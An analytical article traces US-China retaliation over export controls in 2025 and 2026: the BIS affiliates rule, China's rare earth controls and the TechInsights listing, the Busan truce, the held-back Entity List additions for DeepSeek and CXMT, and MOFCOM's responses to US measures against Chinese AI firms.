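The usual estimate is that the affiliates rule affected about 20,000 companies in China. It comes from WireScreen (2025), a firm that sells data on Chinese company ownership. WireScreen started from roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List and found more than 20,000 entities at least half-owned by them. The figure includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so the number that could place an order is lower. WireScreen also found that only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the ownership threshold, so the effect was concentrated in large groups. The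 Wire China, using WireScreen's data, reported that Huawei had 131 subsidiaries outside the restrictions that summer.

BIS expected the change to the Entity List to add only 170 licence applications a year. Either it thought few of these subsidiaries bought American goods, or it assumed suppliers would give up the sales rather than apply for licences they were unlikely to get.

MOFCOM protested the same day. China Daily's *China urges US to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms* (2025) is timestamped 11:45 pm Beijing time, and Geopolitechs (2025) puts the statement about an hour after the announcement. In the newsletter's translation, MOFCOM called the rule "extremely egregious", which is stronger than anything it had said about Zhipu, Inspur or Shanghai Fudan. The rule's size and timing partly explain the stronger language. Both governments had reported progress after the Madrid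 talks, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly promised no new technology restrictions.

### Drone parts, then rare earths

On 8 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 26 more entities and three addresses, including 16 companies in China. BIS said that 15 of the 16 had helped to procure American electronics found in the wreckage of armed drones flown by Iranian proxies, including the Houthis and Hamas, and that the other had supplied front companies for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. None of the 16 was listed for work on AI. In a short statement, MOFCOM accused the US of overstretching national security and of "long-arm jurisdiction", and promised "necessary measures". It did not mention drones or repeat its earlier question about timing.

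The next day, the first working day after China's National Day holiday, MOFCOM issued seven announcements, some jointly with the customs administration. Six imposed export controls on rare earths and the equipment and technology for processing them, on lithium batteries and their materials, and on synthetic diamond and other superhard materials. The seventh put 14 foreign entities on the Unreliable Entity List.

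The most far-reaching was Announcement No. 61. It required a Chinese licence for certain goods made outside China if specified Chinese rare earth materials accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare earth technology. MOFCOM would by default refuse applications involving foreign military users, companies on its export control list or watch list, and any company at least half owned by one of these. It would decide case by case on rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with 256 layers or more, and for AI with potential military uses. As Geopolitechs points out, the chip thresholds nearly match those in the American chip controls. *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, by the law firm White & Case, calls the ownership clause China's own "Affiliates Rule".

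Despite the resemblance, it is unclear whether MOFCOM admitted to retaliating. Announcement No. 61 gives only national security and national interests as its purpose. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), understood a ministry spokesman to be presenting the new measures as a response to both the risk of diversion and the US rule of 29 September. But a few days later, after President Trump had threatened a 100 percent tariff, MOFCOM published answers that described the rare earth controls as "normal actions" to refine China's export control system and said it had notified other countries in advance.

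In the same answers, MOFCOM complained that the US had introduced a string of restrictions in the 20 days since the Madrid talks, including new Entity List additions and an affiliates rule that hit "thousands of Chinese companies". It cited these as evidence of American double standards, not as the reason for its rare earth controls. But when a reporter asked about China's new port fees on American ships, MOFCOM called them "countermeasures" to US port fees. It evidently chose not to describe the rare earth controls as retaliation. One likely reason is that doing so would have made them harder to defend as a non-proliferation measure.

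Even so, the controls were very probably a response to the affiliates rule. Their ownership clause copies that rule, which was then ten days old, and the Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, whom Geopolitechs quotes, traced the whole round of tensions to 29 September. But ten days is too short to have built the rest of the system. China had already created the legal power to control foreign-made goods in regulations it issued in October 2024, and Ren Yi, a widely read blogger, argued that such a system takes years to build and that Beijing had kept it ready for a provocation. On that view, which fits the evidence best, the affiliates rule determined when China imposed the controls and perhaps prompted one of their clauses.

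The listing of Shanghai Fudan and Sino IC played a smaller part, if any. MOFCOM's complaint covered the period since the Madrid talks, and the two firms were listed two days before the talks.

### TechInsights

Most of the 14 entities on the Unreliable Entity List that day were defence or drone companies, such as AeroVironment, BAE Systems, Inc. and the counter-drone firm Dedrone by Axon. TechInsights was different. It is a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. In 2023 it showed that SMIC had made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in spite of American controls, and it later helped to reveal the TSMC-made chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B. MOFCOM listed it after it had reported foreign components in Huawei's latest AI chips, according to Gülen (2025), in *What did TechInsights find in Huawei’s chips to get banned by China?*

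The penalties include the usual bans on trade with China and investment there. Nobody in China may deal with the listed entities either, and China Daily's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that the announcement specifically mentioned giving them data or sensitive information. That restriction would matter little to a drone maker but much more to TechInsights, which sells information.

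MOFCOM gave three grounds for the 14 listings, without saying which applied to whom: military and technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China, and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese enterprises. The first fits the drone companies, and the second could refer to the Halifax International Security Forum, a conference organisation also listed. The third best fits TechInsights, since its work on the Ascend 910B had led to a US Commerce Department investigation.

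This was the closest a Chinese listing had yet come to a reply over AI chips. The target was best known for its work on Huawei's AI processors, and MOFCOM's stated grounds included help for governments that restrict Chinese firms. Neither was true of the earlier listings of American drone makers and arms suppliers. Still, MOFCOM did not declare the listing to be retaliation. Its explanation did not mention chips, Huawei or the Entity List, and it cited conduct "in recent years" without identifying any US act. The listing also punished a Canadian supplier of evidence and left American chip designers and the officials who write the Entity List untouched. It was a reply to the enforcement of US chip controls more than to any round of US listings.

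### The truce

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October. The next day MOFCOM announced the central exchange, in which the US would suspend the affiliates rule for a year and China would do the same with its export controls of 9 October. The law firm Pillsbury quotes the two commitments, which MOFCOM placed one after the other. The pairing shows that Beijing was willing to treat the two measures as equivalent to get a deal, despite what it had said about "normal actions". It does not prove that the rule had caused the controls, because negotiators can trade unrelated things.

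China also suspended six export control announcements from 7 November (Jones Day, 2025). From 10 November it lifted export control measures against 15 US entities and kept those against another 16 suspended for a year (Reuters, *China rolls back, suspends retaliatory measures against some US entities*, 2025). It dropped the Unreliable Entity List measures of 4 March 2025 and continued to suspend those of 4 April. The White House announced that China would also end its investigations of US companies in the chip supply chain (Lowenkron, Bloomberg, 2025). MOFCOM had sent out questionnaires in the analogue chip case only about ten days earlier.

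The US suspension gave relief only to companies restricted through the affiliates rule, not to Shanghai Fudan, Sino IC and the others that BIS had named. MOFCOM welcomed the pause and said the two sides would keep discussing what should follow it, according to MLex's *China welcomes US pause on export-control 'affiliates rule,' seeks further talks* (2025).

In November 2026, both governments extended their suspensions by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) attributes the Chinese extension for the 11 firms listed on 4 April 2025 to an agreement in the eighth round of trade talks.

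| Measure | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's export controls of 9 October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | January 2027 |
| China's Unreliable Entity List measures of 4 April 2025 (11 firms) | November 2026 | 9 January 2027 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not abandoned the affiliates rule. It wrote in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that it would consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking. Without another extension, the restrictions will return in January.

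Under the truce, China suspended its rare earth controls in return for relief from the affiliates rule, but it kept its ban on TechInsights, the company that had exposed Huawei's suppliers. The TechInsights listing is not among the six announcements that China suspended, and MOFCOM lifted or paused only the Unreliable Entity List measures of March and April, according to China Daily's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025). Global Trade Alert records no revocation date for the listing.

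## 2026: listings held back, and replies to other US measures

BIS stopped adding names to the Entity List after the truce of October 2025. Its round of 8 October 2025, over electronics for Iranian-backed drones, was the last for more than 13 months. MOFCOM still protested against US measures in 2026, but these came mostly from other agencies. Twice that year the ministry said openly that it was retaliating, which it had never clearly done over an Entity List round.

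### The listings that BIS did not publish

According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published on 16 June 2026, the US government was delaying Entity List additions for DeepSeek, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and more than 100 other companies that it considered security risks. DeepSeek is the AI developer whose low-cost model surprised the industry in January 2025, and CXMT is China's leading maker of memory chips. The interagency committee that decides on listings approved both in 2025, but the Commerce Department has not published the decisions, and they have no effect on suppliers until it does.

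A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced American chips illegally through shell companies in Southeast Asia. CXMT was already on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies. One of Reuters' sources said at least 75 Chinese entities working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models had gone through the committee. Another said officials had identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

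In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Koren and Spicher (2026) calculated that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. BIS made none between 8 October 2025 and 26 June 2026, the date of their count, when the earlier rate would have produced about seven rounds.

BIS resumed adding companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 with seven firms, none of them in China. Three are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. The main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based former major customer of Nvidia that US authorities are investigating over the possible diversion of chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule, notes that BIS alleged a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say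 that any had taken place.

One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and AI company. According to corporate records cited in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026), a Malaysian company in the Megaspeed group pledged computer equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would seek "all legal avenues" to defend itself. The listing does not extend to Alibaba itself. MOFCOM does not appear to have responded to the listing.

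As of 5 December 2026, these seven appear to be the only additions since October 2025. DeepSeek and CXMT remain unlisted.

### Did fear of retaliation stop the listings?

The most direct evidence comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties because he feared escalating tensions. When Reuters asked why the additions had stopped, BIS said only that it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis".

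The timing fits this account. MOFCOM had promised "necessary measures" after successive rounds of listings, but BIS kept making them, so the promises alone evidently did not deter it. In October 2025 China showed it was willing to restrict rare earths, which American defence, car and chip companies need. The listings stopped that month. Koren and Spicher describe China's response to the affiliates rule as retaliation and say that the US Commerce Department paused export control actions affecting China after the leaders' meeting in Busan, South Korea.

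However, the affiliates rule was far broader than a listing, and China had never reacted nearly as strongly to ordinary Entity List additions. Nobody knows whether listing DeepSeek would bring back the rare earth controls, and Reuters' sources did not say which Chinese measure Kessler was worried about.

Summit diplomacy is a rival explanation. Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in 2026, and the administration may have held back listings to secure trade agreements, with no particular Chinese threat in mind. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, expressed a similar view when he told Reuters that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". The two motives are hard to separate. One of Washington's main gains from the truce was the suspension of the rare earth controls, so an official who wanted to protect the truce was also trying to avoid retaliation.

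The pause could also reflect wider inaction at BIS. In early 2025 BIS promised to replace a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to American AI chips, but by June 2026 it had published no replacement and was not enforcing the old rule either. This slowness could help explain why BIS listed nobody from other countries. If Kessler was worried only about Beijing, he could have kept listing companies in, say, Russia or Iran (though many of the networks that supply those countries run through China). Slowness is a poor explanation for the failure to list the Chinese names, since the committee had already approved them and publishing a list takes much less work than writing a regulation.

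Fear of Chinese retaliation was therefore probably a major reason BIS held back the Chinese names, but it doesn't explain the whole pause. The rest of the US government still took several actions against Chinese technology companies that year, and BIS itself issued a major new chip rule in November 2026. At most, the threat of retaliation temporarily deterred BIS from listing Chinese companies.

Critics of the pause argue that the list quickly loses value if BIS doesn't maintain it. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at CSIS, compared it to whack-a-mole in an interview with Reuters and said American technology was probably reaching adversaries as a result. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name in 2022 and 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each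 time.

This argument is stronger for obscure firms than for famous ones. Every American supplier has heard of DeepSeek and can guess that dealing with it is risky. One of Reuters' sources said that other Chinese companies were due for listing because they had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. The source thought listing these lesser-known firms mattered more, because suppliers may not know what they do.

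In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, welcomed the pause as "a positive signal" that could help to stabilise relations, if the report was true. He also claimed that export controls and listings had done little to slow China's technological progress and had pushed its companies to innovate. If he is right, the United States gives up little by holding back. Asked about the Reuters report, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian repeated China's opposition to the Entity List and gave the United States no credit for restraint.

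### June: a declared reply to the Pentagon

While the US Commerce Department held back, the Pentagon published an updated list of alleged Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, months after releasing an earlier version and quickly withdrawing it without explanation (The Straits Times, *China ‘firmly opposed’ to US blacklist of Chinese companies*, 2026). The new version has 188 entries (Jamison, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, 2026). The additions included Alibaba, the search and AI company Baidu, the carmakers BYD and NIO, and the robot maker Unitree. Being on this list does not restrict what American companies may export to a firm.

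China's Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" the next day (Global Times, *China urges US to correct mistakes after US adds Alibaba, BYD*, 2026). MOFCOM had issued its own protest by 13 June. Besides the standard charges, it accused the US of ignoring what the two presidents had agreed in Beijing (Tao and Qi, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*, 2026).

On 22 June, the first working day after a public holiday, MOFCOM put ten American entities on its export control list. This was two weeks after the Pentagon's move, similar to the gap between some earlier American listings and Chinese restrictions. This time the connection does not have to be inferred, because the spokesperson named the expanded Pentagon list as a reason, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list following US expansion* (2026).

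The companies on the two sides have little in common. The best-known Chinese names on the Pentagon's list are large businesses that sell mostly to the public. MOFCOM chose much less famous American firms, most of them with an obvious connection to defence:

- Aveox, Red Cat Holdings and its subsidiary Teal Drones work on drones.
- IMSAR makes radar for reconnaissance, and Jaia Robotics makes underwater vehicles.
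- Ball Aerospace, Oshkosh Defense and L3Harris Maritime Services are military suppliers.
- MP Materials and USA Rare Earth are rare earth companies.

MOFCOM chose no American counterpart to Alibaba or Baidu, such as a cloud provider or a developer of large AI models. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Tao and Qi that this showed restraint, because China had aimed only at items tied to the military while the US had invented military links for civilian companies. MOFCOM may also have had a more practical reason, since an export ban would barely affect a software company. A ban is more likely to affect the two rare earth firms, because China dominates their industry.

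Taiwan may also have influenced the choice. Tao and Qi note that Jaia Robotics joined an American trade delegation to the island in 2024, and that Red Cat and L3Harris Maritime Services attended a defence exhibition in Taipei in 2025. MOFCOM did not mention this. It is quite possible that China timed its action to the Pentagon's list but chose its targets partly because of older grievances.

On the same day, China's Ministry of Finance separately barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 US companies, including Lockheed Martin, but exempted goods from American-funded businesses operating in China. The exemption protects foreign investment in the country, which Beijing wants.

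### August: countermeasures to two more agencies

MOFCOM was even more explicit on 5 August. In a statement headed "Countermeasures", MOFCOM complained about two American agencies by name. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, had restricted Chinese testing laboratories, drones, home routers and submarine cables, among other things. The Department of Homeland Security had added more than 40 Chinese entities to its forced-labour list, which keeps goods out of the United States if officials link their makers to forced labour in Xinjiang. (That list is also called an "Entity List", but it is separate from the BIS one and restricts imports, not exports.)

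MOFCOM was particularly annoyed that Homeland Security had acted on 31 July, the day after a video call between the two countries' chief trade negotiators. It said China had "no choice" but to respond, and announced five steps:

1. It tightened controls on exports of drones, drone parts and drone technology to the United States.
2. It suspended follow-up factory inspections by US-based bodies for China's compulsory product certificate.
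3. It put an American testing company, Compliance Testing LLC, on a list of targets for countermeasures.
4. It opened a national security investigation into imported office machines that print and copy.
5. It put six more American entities on the list of targets.

Several of these measures mirror the American ones. The FCC had restricted Chinese drones and testing laboratories, and China responded by restricting drone exports and American testing and certification. The match would suggest retaliation even if MOFCOM had not stated its motives.

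MOFCOM described its countermeasures as "restrained in general" and threatened more if the US kept introducing restrictions. It evidently wanted to punish the two agencies without ending the truce. The August case also shows that MOFCOM still declared retaliation during the truce, so concern about provoking the US does not explain why it avoided the word when responding to measures against AI companies later that year.

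### Four statements about AI firms

Between July and November, MOFCOM issued four statements on US measures or threats against Chinese AI companies. Two concerned distillation, which is training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other model's abilities. Reuters reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of illicitly using distillation to copy capabilities from its Claude models.

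| Date in 2026 | What the US had done | What MOFCOM promised | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Officials threatened investigations and sanctions over distillation | "All necessary measures" | If an act does substantive harm to China's interests |
| 9 September | Accused Chinese firms of "industrial-scale" distillation | "Resolute countermeasures" | If the US suppresses Chinese AI firms on the pretext of distillation |
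| 20 October | Told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and sanctioned five companies | "All necessary measures" | None |
| 17 November | Restricted remote access to advanced chips | "Countermeasures" | If the US insists on "going its own way" |

On distillation, MOFCOM argued about the facts, which it had hardly ever done when BIS accused a company of helping the military. In its statement of 27 July, MOFCOM said that Chinese and American models had come out at nearly the same time and that some Chinese models were ahead. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to China's open-source models. In September it said that distillation was a neutral and common technique (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*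 (2026)).

These arguments only partly answer the accusation. Similar release dates make it less likely that a Chinese firm copied one particular American model, but the firm could have trained on an earlier version. American companies do not deny that distillation is a common technique, but they object to developers extracting capabilities from a rival's model without permission. MOFCOM's charge of double standards is stronger if American firms did the same to Chinese models that were not open for such use, but MOFCOM gave no examples.

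The September threat was the most precise of the four because it specified both the US action that would trigger a response and the kind of response. The US acted against Chinese AI companies the following month, but not over distillation. The ban on Chinese AI products in federal civilian agencies was imposed on national security grounds. The State Department's sanctions concerned Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. They targeted Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded; MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had invested in it; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus (AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026)).

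MOFCOM could therefore treat its September condition as unmet, and it did not repeat the word "countermeasures". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry promised to watch developments closely and take "all necessary measures". This was milder than the September language, even though the US had moved from accusations to sanctions. MOFCOM may have softened its response partly because little was at stake. Federal agencies were probably never large customers for Chinese AI, and none of the five sanctioned companies is a leading developer.

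On 16 November, BIS issued new controls on advanced chips and on foreign data centres that offer remote access to computing power (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley). Chinese AI developers had been renting time abroad on American chips they could not import, so the rule threatened an important part of their supply of computing power. The next day, MOFCOM accused the US of interfering in trade between China and other countries, and this time it threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

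The condition attached to that threat is vague. MOFCOM did not say what would count as the US insisting on going its own way, or when it would decide, so it can carry out the threat at any time or not at all. On an ordinary reading, the US had already gone its own way, since BIS had already issued the rule, which took effect two days after MOFCOM's statement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The wording also leaves Washington room to soften the rule in negotiations.

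In these statements, "countermeasures" appears only conditionally, as a warning. In June and August, MOFCOM announced its restrictions and explained why on the same day. So although a conditional threat of countermeasures is more specific than the usual "necessary measures", it does not mean that a penalty is ready.

As of 5 December 2026, China does not appear to have taken any action that MOFCOM linked to any of the four statements. The countermeasures of 5 August came nine days after the first statement, but MOFCOM blamed them on the FCC and Homeland Security and did not mention distillation. On 9 November, less than three weeks after promising "all necessary measures" over the October sanctions, MOFCOM extended the truce's relief for 11 American firms and reminded Chinese companies that they could apply to do business with those firms.
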